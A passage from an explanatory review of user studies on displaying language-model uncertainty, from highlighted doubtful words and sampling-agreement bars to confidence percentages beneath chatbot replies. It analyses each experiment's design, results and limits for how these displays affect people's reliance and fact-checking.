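Marking doubtful words might reassure readers because a fluent answer consists largely of predictable words. Much of a wrong answer can therefore stay unshaded, and readers might take the unshaded parts as checked. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly suggest that word-level cues offer "local reassurance". The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared three displays with the unscored group on about ten outcomes, and one or two of thirty such comparisons would be significant by chance even if the displays had no effect.

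Final accuracy was 65.7% without a score, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with scored steps and 61.7% with the whole-answer score. None of the differences was significant. The ranking also depends on the model being wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the raw rates in the table, final accuracy would be 79% without a score, 73% with the whole-answer score and 83% with shaded words. Shading would then rank first, even though it would not help people find the errors.

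### Were the scores any good?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays didn't improve accuracy because the questions were hard and because models are often overconfident. Overconfidence doesn't explain the whole-answer result well. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, and three of the four right answers had scores of 7%, 21% and 52%. The AUC for these seven answers is 0.92, and for all eight it is at least 0.69, whatever the remaining answer's score. The average uncertainty for all eight is between 42% and 55%, and half of the answers were wrong, so overall the model was not overconfident on these questions.

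A person who rejected every answer with more than 50% uncertainty would have got five or six of the eight questions right (62.5% or 75%). The people who saw the uncertainty scores averaged 61.7%, even though they also had the text, the links and a search engine. They don't seem to have made good use of scores that could have helped them.

(This says little about how good GPT-4o mini's scores are in general. There were only eight questions, and the researchers chose them to cover a range of uncertainty.)

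One possible reason is that nobody told participants where the number came from. Several complained about this, and some felt the model's certainty didn't match the quality of its answers. Participants also didn't get the kind of feedback that had helped people in the betting game learn to follow the scores.

Some people may also have mistaken the uncertainty score for a confidence score, since a long bar with "87%" beside it usually means something good. These people would accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which is the pattern in the raw table. Acceptance rates for single questions could test this. If people misread the bar, the score should have raised acceptance most for the answer with 87% uncertainty, which wrongly said that the drug dupilumab was not approved for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis. At least one participant in this group read the score correctly, since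 they described digging for facts when it was around 50%.

The scores lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5 without a score and 3.96 with scored steps. The drop was smaller with the whole-answer score and not significant with shaded words. Only about two thirds of the final answers were right, so slightly lower confidence was probably appropriate.

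### Scores and fact-checking

A score could help people decide when to look something up, even if they can't judge the answer from it. Ideally, they would check more of the wrong answers and spend less time checking the right ones. After each question, participants reported whether they had based their answer on their own internet search.

| | Searched, model right | Searched, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
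| No score | 48% | 57% |
| Whole answer | 38% | 53% |
| Steps | 29% | 39% |
| Words | 45% | 55% |

With the whole-answer score, people searched significantly more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, a difference of 15 points. Without a score, the difference was 9 points and not significant. These differences are close enough that the same underlying behaviour could easily have produced both, so they don't show that the score directed people's searches. Most of the change was on the right answers. People who saw the score searched less when the model was right and did not search more when it was wrong, so at best the score saved them some unnecessary searches.

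The scored steps had a larger effect. The researchers' logs show that people in this group opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the unscored group, and ran a web search on 25%, compared with 34%. Both differences were significant. More of them also said they had relied on the model's answer. Villavicencio and colleagues think participants used the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of looking elsewhere. One participant in this group hadn't verified anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

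People checked less but were almost as accurate (64.6% versus 65.7%). The diagram may have been a decent substitute for checking, or checking may not have helped much anyway. Some of the links were broken or irrelevant, and one person who reported verifying answers carefully still got only half of the questions right. Checking less might reduce accuracy more if the sources were good. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, whereas explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers.

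None of the three score displays clearly led more people to use the search engine, whereas a written "I'm not sure" seemed to do so in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that participants in the score study were already sceptical, so a warning had less to add. Many in the group that saw no scores wrote that they checked because they knew chatbots make mistakes, and the search panel was always on the screen.

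### What the comparison can't separate

The three displays differ in more than how finely they divide the answer. The whole-answer and step scores are self-reported, while the word scores are token likelihoods, and the researchers adjusted only the step scores. The step diagram also shows arguments for and against the answer, so it works partly as an explanation. If the step group checked less, these arguments may have been the reason, rather than the numbers attached to them.

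Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences deliberately, arguing that each level of detail has its own usual method and that forcing one method on all three would be unrealistic. The study is therefore a fair comparison of three products a company might build, but a poor test of whether people prefer scores for answers, steps or words. A better test could compute all three scores from token likelihoods and show them as percentages in the text.

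The study was also not designed to detect a change in the gap. The researchers calculated that they needed 45 people per group to detect a doubling of the odds of an outcome, such as a rise in agreement from 67% to about 80%. The gap is a difference between two rates that each use half of the data, so its margin of error is twice as wide as the one for overall agreement, and detecting a change of the same size would take about four times as many people.

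### Highlighted words in law-test questions

The preregistered experiment by Bo and colleagues had about a hundred people per group, and one group saw highlighted words. Everyone answered two of the law-test questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with GPT-4o's advice. The researchers asked participants not to use outside help, so a highlight could only affect how they read the advice.

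To make the highlights, the researchers recorded the logarithm of each token's likelihood as GPT-4o wrote. Tokens with a value below −1 (a likelihood under 37%) got a strong red highlight and the label "uncertain". Those between −1 and −0.5 (37% to 61%) got a light pink highlight and the label "slightly uncertain". The researchers then edited the highlights by hand, extending them to whole words and removing them from words like "the". Participants saw no numbers, and although every page explained what the colours meant, none said that they came from token likelihoods.

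For the logic questions, following the advice means switching to the option it recommends. For the jars it is a matter of degree, which the researchers measured like this:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 500, is advised 900 and settles on 700 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. In the table, advice counts as followed at three different weights. "Good" advice would have improved the person's answer. The analysis leaves out cases where the person had already agreed with the model.

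| | Good advice followed, plain | Good advice followed, highlighted | Bad advice followed, plain | Bad advice followed, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 66% | 52% | 56% | 38% |
| Jars, any move towards the advice | 91% | 93% | 85% | 77% |
| Jars, more than halfway | 80% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Jars, all the way | 47% | 30% | 32% | 23% |

On the logic questions, highlighting cut overreliance by 18 points, a significant drop. But people also followed good advice 14 points less often, though that change was not significant by itself. Most of the visible effect is that people followed advice less often, whether it was good or bad. The gap between how often they followed good and bad advice widened by only 4 points, from 10 to 14. With so few questions per person, the margin of error for that change is around 20 points, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting improved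 people's judgement a little, a lot or not at all.

On the jars, highlighting mainly made people reluctant to adopt the model's number outright. They still moved towards good advice, but significantly fewer adopted it completely. At the strictest threshold, which counts only complete adoption, the gap narrowed from 15 points to 7, while at the loosest it widened from 6 to 16. Either conclusion could be supported by picking one threshold, so it is useful that the researchers report all three.

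People also rated their confidence in each answer before and after the advice. On the logic questions, those who saw highlights gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. Highlighting was the only intervention for which this difference was significant. It was also the only one that people rated below plain advice on all three measures: whether the advice seemed accurate, whether it was helpful and whether it made them more confident. They also spent longer on it.

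By comparison, the fixed disclaimer widened the gap on the logic questions from 10 points to 27. The disclaimer was one sentence telling people to verify the information, and it was the same for good and bad advice. It still did better than highlighting, which has at least some connection to what the model was unsure of.

The jar questions also show that highlighting doubtful words can't mark a step missing from the answer, whatever threshold is chosen. In one of the printed examples, the model estimates the volume of the jar, divides it by the volume of a chickpea and arrives at 887, when the jar held 403. Part of the error is that the model left out the air between the chickpeas, which it did account for in an example about jellybeans.

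The researchers also produced the wrong advice on the logic questions deliberately, generating both right and wrong advice for each question so that they could show either. If they had to steer the model towards a wrong option, the likelihood it assigned to its words may have had little to do with any doubt about the answer. Highlights might be more useful on mistakes a model makes without steering.

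### Which words should be highlighted?

A word can be unlikely without being wrong. A new variable, for example, can have many reasonable names, so a model gives any particular one a low likelihood. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting the words people are likely to change works better than highlighting unlikely words.

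Thirty programmers at a large technology company were given three short Python tasks. For each task, they had ten minutes to fix a solution containing errors, produced by OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. Each programmer worked once with plain code, once with highlights on tokens with a likelihood below about 69%, and once with highlights on tokens that an "edit model" predicted programmers would change. Nine other programmers had already corrected the same code, with six working on each task, and the edit model highlighted whatever at least four of the six had edited. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

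One task was to write a number in base 7, and the solution wrongly added a "0" to every result. The edit model highlighted only that "0", while the likelihood method highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return".

| | Plain code | Low-likelihood highlights | Predicted-edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
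| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Low-likelihood highlights gave no benefit over plain code on any measure. Participants were significantly faster with predicted edits than with low-likelihood highlights, but only marginally faster than with plain code (p = 0.066). The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. The time limit probably hid some of the effect, since 70% of attempts without predicted edits reached it, compared with 44% of attempts with them.

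When the programmers saw plain code, they left unchanged 53.5% of the tokens that the edit model would have highlighted. When those tokens were highlighted, they left 35.3% unchanged. For the low-likelihood tokens, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%, and one participant described those highlights as "noise". So the programmers responded to highlights that pointed to something that plausibly needed changing and mostly ignored the others.

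The edit model effectively had access to six people's corrections of the same code it was marking. A real one would have to predict edits to new code, and Vasconcelos and colleagues present theirs as a test of the idea. Even these near-ideal highlights were incomplete. Removing the "0" was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the code still failed in one unusual case. Three of the nine people shown predicted edits submitted it like that, about the same share as in the other conditions, but they did so faster. They may have relied too much on the highlights, though three people are far too few to tell.

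Afterwards, the researchers showed the programmers a design with one score for the whole piece of code. Most disliked it because it wouldn't help them find the error. One said, "if it is not 100 percent correct, we still need to debug it". That objection is stronger for code, which the user has to repair, than for a yes/no question, where a single number may be enough for someone deciding whether to accept the answer.

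Highlighting by likelihood has worked well in at least one experiment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 120 people compared pairs of cars by asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for their cargo space and length. One group saw plain answers, another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a likelihood of 50% or less, and the last group also saw the more likely ones in green. All groups did about equally well on two routine comparisons. On a third, where the model tended to get the cargo space wrong, 26% of people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green.

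People did this by asking follow-up questions. Among those who saw highlights and put the whole comparison into their first query, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. With plain answers, 2 of 19 did so whether the answer was right or wrong. Ideally, a score would also lead people to check more when the answer is wrong.

Several things made the task easier than the medical questions. The highlights marked only the measurements, which were what people needed for their decision. A measurement also has few synonyms, so a low likelihood is more likely to mean doubt about the fact than a choice between wordings. A second query usually gave the right figure, because the researchers secretly supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third comparison. As a result, red appeared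 mostly where there was an error. With an ordinary model, people would also see red on correct figures and no red on some wrong ones, and the experiment doesn't show how long they would keep checking.

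## Prototype chatbots that score answers by repeated sampling or hallucination checks

Sampling agreement is harder to compute for a long answer than for a short one such as "Paris", because two biographies of the same person rarely contain exactly the same facts, and almost no sample would agree with the whole text. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) built a working interface that avoids this problem by scoring each claim separately.

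### How RELIC compares samples

1. The user types a request, such as "Tell me about Rodrigo Hernández". InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, writes an answer and then answers the same request again, 20 more times in the researchers' tests.
2. The model splits the first answer into single claims, such as "Rodrigo is Spanish".
3. It turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
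4. A smaller question-answering model looks for the answer in every sample.
5. Another model compares what it finds. "Spanish" and "from Spain" go into one group, and "Portuguese" counts as a contradiction.

The interface puts a short bar above each key word in the answer. The blue part shows the share of samples that support it, the orange part shows the share that contradict it, and the empty part shows the share that don't address it. Users can click a bar to see the alternatives and how many samples gave each one, then read the sentences themselves. They can also edit the answer and get new bars.

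A single percentage would hide the difference between a fact that other samples contradict and a fact that they leave out.

### Why token likelihoods were hard to read

Before designing the interface, Cheng and colleagues interviewed five people who used language models daily: a journalist, two doctoral students in business and two language-technology researchers. Each answered factual questions using OpenAI's Playground, a web page that can display token likelihoods. Four, including both researchers, looked at the likelihoods, and all four concluded that they couldn't judge a statement from those numbers alone.

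One participant pointed out that a low likelihood may only reflect a choice between "footballer" and "football player". Another would believe a statement only if all its relevant tokens had high likelihoods, which meant combining several numbers by eye. This second participant still found the display useful as a rough warning, and took a passage full of unlikely tokens as a sign that the model was making things up.

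All five also generated several answers to the same question, but never more than five. One said that three matching answers were enough to trust the model, and that they would read only three even if they had ten. Three matching answers are a weak test, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time will give it in all three samples more than a fifth of the time.

### Ten people check a biography

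Ten other people then used RELIC to check and correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic lawn flamingo. All of them called the number of supporting samples the most important cue. Some deleted any detail that most samples left out, while another kept such details unless a sample contradicted them.

Several participants made doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. One changed "2007" to "2000s" because the samples gave different years, all after 2000. Others shortened the birthplace "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because every alternative was in the same state. These corrections were sensible, and participants would not have known to make them from a single score for the whole biography.

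On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated RELIC 5.7 for ease of use and 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. But nobody checked the biography without RELIC for comparison, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how many errors participants removed or how many true statements they deleted. The study therefore shows that people could use the display, but not that it improved their judgement.

### The same mistake in every sample

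The researchers tested the scores separately on 338 biographies in which human annotators had marked each claim as true or false. The average AUC within a biography was 0.86 for InstructGPT and 0.76 for ChatGPT, so agreement separated true claims from false ones fairly well.

However, the scores were too low when read as percentages. About 51% of InstructGPT's checkable claims were true, but the published averages imply that only about 36% of the samples supported a typical claim. For ChatGPT, the figures are 66% and 51%. This is probably because a biography leaves out many true details, so a sample can fail to support a claim that the model would have confirmed if asked. Deleting every claim with less than 50% support would remove a lot of true information.

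False claims with high support are more dangerous. To find them, Cheng and colleagues took the claims that annotators had marked false and checked by hand the tenth with the highest support, 300 claims. The annotators had been wrong about 172 of these, which were true, and this is evidence that support is a useful signal of accuracy. The other 128 were real errors that the models kept repeating.

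In 46 of these, the model mistook the person for someone else, for example by calling the political activist Zamfir Arbore a musician. Another 21 gave a wrong number, such as the claim that Takeo Miki was Japan's 41st prime minister instead of its 66th. Ten were out of date, including a claim that the footballer Mauro Icardi still played for Inter Milan. Most of the rest were vague or got another detail wrong, such as a birthplace. InstructGPT said John Estes was born in Nashville, when he was born in the much smaller town of Ripley. The researchers link such mistakes to how often a fact appears in the training data.

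Drawing more samples doesn't help with these errors. If a model names the wrong birthplace 90% of the time, it will do so in about 18 of 20 samples, or 180 of 200. The larger sample estimates more precisely how often the model repeats the claim, but adds no evidence about whether the claim is true. The models in this test date from 2022 and 2023. Newer ones may make fewer such errors, but checking for agreement between samples would still miss the ones that remain.

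### One answer or ten

A simpler way to reveal disagreement is to show people the samples. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, gave 19 people, nearly all of them university students, answers by OpenAI's GPT-4 in three conditions:

- one answer
- ten answers to the same question
- ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour

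Each person kept the same question throughout, which was either who invented the lightbulb, a logic puzzle, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, or how to keep a healthy work-life balance. After each condition, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, their trust in the model and how human it seemed. The condition had no significant effect on any of these.

With only 19 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Average trust across questions may also be the wrong measure, because a display that worked perfectly would raise trust when ten answers matched and lower it when they conflicted, which could leave the average unchanged.

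The interviews suggest that people treated the ten answers as a check on one another. One person with the Jupiter question said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another, who had the logic puzzle, took the variety as a sign that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". But one person thought that differing answers about the lightbulb made the model look more knowledgeable.

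The logic puzzle also shows how this habit can mislead. The task is to work out which of three girls has an elder brother, and the right answer is Clarissa. Of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. An agreement score based on those opening sentences would give the wrong answer 80% and the right one 20%. But five of the eight go on to say that Keira's brother must be younger than her, a contradiction that someone reading the text could notice but someone shown only the 80% score could not.

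Participants answered their question again in each condition, but the published results don't say whether seeing ten answers helped them get it right.

Variation seems to have been more useful to people who couldn't check an answer themselves. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, worked with 15 blind or low-vision people who regularly used AI image descriptions. Their prototype collected three descriptions from each of three models and merged them, so that "the chair is red" could become "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". It also summarised where the descriptions agreed and differed.

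With this display, people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as when they saw a single description. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, so part of the increase may come from general suspicion.

Comparing answers from several models can reveal errors that repeatedly sampling one model may miss, because an error that only one model makes will show up as a disagreement. The comparison won't reveal an error that all the models learned from similar training data.

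The prototype could show support as a percentage, but by default it showed a count as one part of a larger display. None of these three studies compared answers with an agreement percentage to the same answers without a score, so they don't show whether the number itself helps. An experiment to test this would need to include errors that the model repeats, because a high percentage could do the most harm for those errors.

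### A score beneath ChatGPT's replies

A system can ask the model to check the answer it has just written instead of sampling it repeatedly. Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues (2024) built *HILL*, a web page that does this for ChatGPT. Under each reply, it shows a confidence score between buttons for sources and details. It also highlights suspected errors in the text.

The system sends the reply back to the same model, GPT-3.5, with several further requests. These ask for supporting web addresses, signs of commercial interest or political bias, a list of factual errors and subjective statements, and a self-assessment from 0 to 100. The score combines the results, each rescaled to between 0 and 1:

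score = 0.5 × self-assessment + 0.3 × error check + 0.1 × sources + 0.05 × politics + 0.05 × commercial interest

The error-check score starts at 1 and drops by 0.25 for each suspected error. The sources score is 0.5 for the first working web address, plus 0.1 for each additional one. An address counts as working if the page loads, even if it doesn't support the answer.

Suppose the model rates a false answer at 95 out of 100, finds no errors in it and supplies one working link. If neutral, non-commercial text gets full marks on the last two parts, the score is 0.475 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 92.5%, and about half of that comes from the model's self-reported confidence.

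Leiser and colleagues tested the system on 128 questions from a reading-comprehension benchmark. Half of the questions had no answer in the benchmark's texts, so "I don't know" could count as correct. The table combines the results for both halves.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 90 | 38 |
| Share with a suspected error | 31% | 63% |
| Average confidence score | 83.8 | 82.4 |

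The error check was moderately informative, with an AUC of 0.66 when used alone as a yes/no warning. The score was almost useless by comparison, because its averages for right and wrong answers differed by only 1.4 points.

The formula seems to have weakened the warning. The check found 73 suspected errors in 52 answers, which should have lowered those answers' scores by about ten points on average. Their scores were only 4.7 points lower than those of the other answers, so the rest of the formula must have offset more than half of the penalty. One possible reason is that "I don't know" contains no errors to flag but gives the model little to rate highly or support with links.

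People liked the score anyway. In an earlier test of mock-ups with different features, nine people clearly preferred a percentage to an uncoloured label of high, medium or low, and several wanted to know how the system had calculated it. In a later survey, 17 people rated HILL 6.7 out of 7 for drawing attention to possible errors, compared with 3.6 for ordinary ChatGPT. They also rated HILL's validity higher, at 6.0 to 4.8, although ChatGPT writes the answers in both.

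Five more people watched videos of both systems answering questions, and one said they would recheck an answer with a low score. Leiser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on behaviour, and that higher trust could increase overreliance when HILL misses an error.

### Numbers, colours and trust

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of displaying factuality scores, which measure how well each part of an answer matches a trusted source. They showed 104 employees of a large technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films beside a passage from Wikipedia. The researchers had written the answer themselves, with about half of it wrong, and had assigned the scores by hand.

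All participants saw the plain text first and then six marked-up versions, in three styles. One style coloured every part of the answer from red to green, another coloured only the parts with low scores, and the third added numbers with coloured underlines. Each style had one version that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms.

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) report this experiment again and add a second one with 104 other employees, who saw either a medical answer or one about human resources. For the second experiment, the researchers put errors into a correct answer and used a program to score each part by its similarity to the original. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, and asterisks mark those that differed significantly from plain text.

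| | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31* | 3.67* | 4.74* | 5.03 |
| Number on every phrase | 3.21* | 3.55* | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62* | 3.34* | 4.72* | 4.23* |
| Number on every term | 3.54* | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57* |

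People liked coloured phrases best in both experiments. Numbers never made checking significantly easier, and in the second experiment, numbers on single terms made it significantly harder than showing no scores did. Clutter probably explains this, since the human-resources answer had 39 marked terms and the one about Beyoncé had ten. One participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

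Participants trusted the system more when it showed scores, even though its answers contained obvious errors. That may be reasonable, because a system is more useful when it flags its own mistakes. But participants always saw the version without scores first, so some of the increase could come from seeing the same text again.

Do and colleagues also found that people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust after seeing the scores, while the others raised theirs. They interpret this as a sign of better-calibrated trust. However, some of this change would happen without the scores, because people who give an unusually high or low rating at first tend to give a more average one next time. The group with high first ratings was also small, with 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second.

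Neither experiment required participants to decide which statements were right, so the ratings can't show whether people found more errors. Trust and ease of checking also didn't always rise together. In the first experiment, numbered references to the source passage raised trust from 2.63 to 3.40 but lowered the rating for ease of checking from 4.29 to 3.81.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested several ways of handling doubtful content with 148 people. Two of the methods, called "opaque" and "ambiguity", led to higher trust than the others, and the researchers discuss hiding content that is less factual as a way to build trust. A company that measured only trust might therefore decide to show readers less.

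### Choosing what to check

A score can also help people decide which claims to look up when they don't have time to check everything. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *U-Lens* with 18 people and long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each person prepared two answers for a teammate and could check only five items in each.

For one answer, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. For the other, people used U-Lens, which marks smaller pieces of text, ranks them by how doubtful they are, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check it. Both displays used the same predictor, which the researchers had trained on 7,059 graded pieces of text, but U-Lens also marked statements that seemed to conflict with each other.

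| | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on items without an error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements of the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |

The differences in wasted checks and time were significant, but the difference in correct judgements was not. U-Lens led people to real errors almost every time, but they often failed to recognise them, perhaps partly because cautious people marked items as impossible to verify. Someone who called every checked item wrong would have been right about 97% of the time with U-Lens and 65% with the labels.

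Mei and colleagues compared two displays that both had scores, so their experiment shows the benefit of ranking and explaining doubtful claims but can't show whether scores themselves help. They counted wasted checks but not the errors that participants missed. Several participants worried about missing errors, and one said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked.

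## 85% or 30% beneath a chatbot's reply: an experiment with 5,151 people

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study than those of the prototype displays, several of which were tested on fewer than 20 people. Between March and June 2025, the team from the University of Copenhagen and Meta interviewed eight chatbot users, surveyed 1,000 others and ran an experiment with 5,151 people. In the experiment, some people saw a percentage beneath a chatbot's reply and others saw the reply alone.

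### Four ways to read 85%

The interviewees were 16 to 29 years old and used AI tools at least weekly. They looked at designs for a conversation about the side effects of a medicine, in which one reply had a confidence score of 85% and the next had 30%. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the percentage in different ways:

- the probability that the reply is right
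- the share of the reply that is right
- how closely the reply follows its source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the reply

Several people moved from one reading to another during the same interview.

How people interpret the score affects whether they check the reply. Suppose a reply makes ten statements and has a score of 85%. People who think the score is the share of statements that are right will expect one or two to be wrong, so they have a good reason to check. People who think it is the probability that the whole reply is right will expect to find nothing wrong. If the score measures how closely the reply matches a source, even 100% doesn't rule out a mistake in the source. People who see a high score as proof of checking have no reason to check. One interviewee assumed that a very confident chatbot had double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

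The number may also be none of these things. Warren and colleagues don't report that any interviewee thought of token likelihoods or sampling agreement.

Weather forecasters have had the same problem for years. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in several cities what such a forecast means. Forecasters mean that it rains after about 30% of such forecasts. People in every European city in the study considered this the least appropriate interpretation. Their first choice was that it would rain 30% of the time, and their second was that it would rain in 30% of the area. The second is much like reading 85% as the share of a reply that is right.

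Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating what class of events a percentage refers to. A chatbot could do this with a line such as "85% of replies with this score are right", if its scores were well calibrated.

### Wanting a score but not asking for one

The survey participants were 1,000 adults in the United States who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified its replies, 14 said they always did, and the rest said they sometimes did. Their most common methods were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said on the internet. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots were among the least common.

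Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice. The figure was 77% for legal matters, 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and role-play. People can consider this important and still rarely ask for a score. Asking takes effort, many people may never have thought of it, and those who have tried it may not have believed the number they got. Showing a score automatically removes only the first two obstacles.

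About 79% of the survey participants were also at least moderately confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's replies. The experiment, which drew on the same kind of online panel, gives reason to doubt that they could.

### One screenshot per person

Each participant saw a screenshot of a question and a chatbot's reply, and had to look at it for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. For each question, the researchers prepared a right reply and a wrong one. The wrong replies recommended watering the plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and gave five times the usual starting dose.

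The experiment used six displays. The numbers of people in the table are estimates from the published statistical tests, assuming that groups with the same design were equally large.

| Display | What people saw with the reply | People |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing | 500 |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% | 1,000 |
| Label | High or low confidence, with the words "Learn more" | 1,000 |
| Bubble | High or low confidence in a prominent chat bubble | 1,000 |
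| Sources | Icons for sources | 500 |
| Sources and wording | Icons and a sentence expressing high or low confidence | 1,000 |

The last display used sentences like the hedging phrases in earlier studies. For the plant, the confident sentence was that plant experts agreed on the advice, and the doubtful one was that few sources gave the same instructions.

The researchers paired high and low confidence scores with right and wrong replies about equally often, so 85% was as likely to appear beneath the wrong dose as beneath the right one, and the score carried no information about correctness. Any difference between the high and low groups must therefore come from the display, which makes the experiment a good test of how strongly people respond to a confidence score. But it can't directly show whether a valid score would help anyone.

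### The score mattered as much as the truth

After looking at the screenshot, people rated the accuracy of the reply on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong replies, all 5,151 people | 3.776 and 3.628 | 0.15 |
| Right and wrong replies, people shown high or low confidence | 3.773 and 3.618 | 0.16 |
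| High and low confidence, the same people | 3.77 and 3.62 | 0.15 |

Changing the displayed confidence had about the same effect as changing the reply from wrong to right. Both effects were statistically significant but small. A difference of 0.15 is equivalent to 15 in every 100 people raising their rating by one point.

The ratings for wrong replies were closer to "mostly accurate" (4) than to "partially accurate" (3). If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the difference in ratings between right and wrong replies corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, which is barely better than guessing.

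High confidence raised the ratings of wrong replies about as much as those of right ones, with no significant interaction between confidence and correctness. If people had mostly recognised the errors, a high confidence score on a wrong reply would have made little difference. The error in the physics reply was visible, since it misstated Newton's second law before using it, but most people probably don't remember enough physics to notice, and few know the correct dose of labetalol.

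It was reasonable for people to follow the score. Nobody had told them that it was unrelated to the truth, and a reader who can't judge a reply has good reason to rate it higher at 85% than at 30%. Their ratings changed surprisingly little, given that someone who took those two numbers literally as probabilities of being right should have given very different ratings.

Warren and colleagues write that confidence indicators appeared to have weaker effects on the medical question. Their test of perceived accuracy doesn't support this, because the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics. The overall rating did differ, with medical replies getting 3.60 and those on the other two topics about 3.74.

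### What an informative score might have done

Since people saw every combination of confidence and correctness, the averages allow a rough estimate of the effect an informative score would have had. The method is similar to the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. One can add the effects of confidence and correctness because the two didn't interact significantly.

| Replies shown with high confidence | Average, right replies | Average, wrong replies | AUC of people's ratings |
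|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the right and half of the wrong (as in the experiment) | 3.77 | 3.62 | 0.55 |
| Three quarters of the right, one quarter of the wrong | 3.81 | 3.58 | 0.57 |
| All of the right, none of the wrong | 3.85 | 3.54 | 0.59 |
| None of the right, all of the wrong | 3.70 | 3.69 | 0.50 |

The score in the second row has an AUC of 0.75, about as good as the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured. It would have raised the AUC of people's ratings by only 0.02. Even the perfect score in the third row would have raised it by only about 0.04, because people responded so weakly to the scores. The score in the last row would have removed people's slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

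These estimates are probably too low for everyday use, where people see many scores and can learn to rely on them, as participants in the betting game did. The estimates pool all four confidence displays and depend on people's first reaction to an unfamiliar display. The AUC here also compares ratings from different people, some of whom give high ratings to everything. Steyvers and colleagues calculated a separate AUC for each person, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

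Still, the table shows that a score helps only if it is informative and people respond to it. When people respond weakly, a good score helps less, but a bad one also does less harm.

### Percentages, labels and sources

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, but some called them vague without an explanation of how the chatbot had calculated them. One person was happy with "high confidence" for a simple question but wanted a percentage for anything about health.

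Of the six displays in the experiment, percentages produced the lowest initial trust and labels the highest. Trust was significantly lower with percentages than with labels or source icons, but the differences were small, at 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Percentages did not differ significantly from no indicator.

This result may not hold for percentages other than 85% and 30%. A reader may find "high confidence" more reassuring than 85%, which implies a 15% chance of error, and "low confidence" less alarming than 30%. Percentages of 95% and 60% might have done better than the verbal labels.

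Low confidence scores could explain most of the apparent advantage of source icons over percentages. Average perceived accuracy was 3.79 with source icons and 3.66 with percentages, but half of the people shown a percentage saw 30%, whereas the source icons came with no such warning. Among people who saw high confidence in any form, the average was 3.77.

The other published averages imply that people with no indicator gave an average rating of about 3.65, with a margin of error of around 0.08. This suggests that high confidence raised ratings by about a tenth of a point, while low confidence barely lowered them. Averaged across the 85% and 30% scores, perceived accuracy was about the same as with no score.

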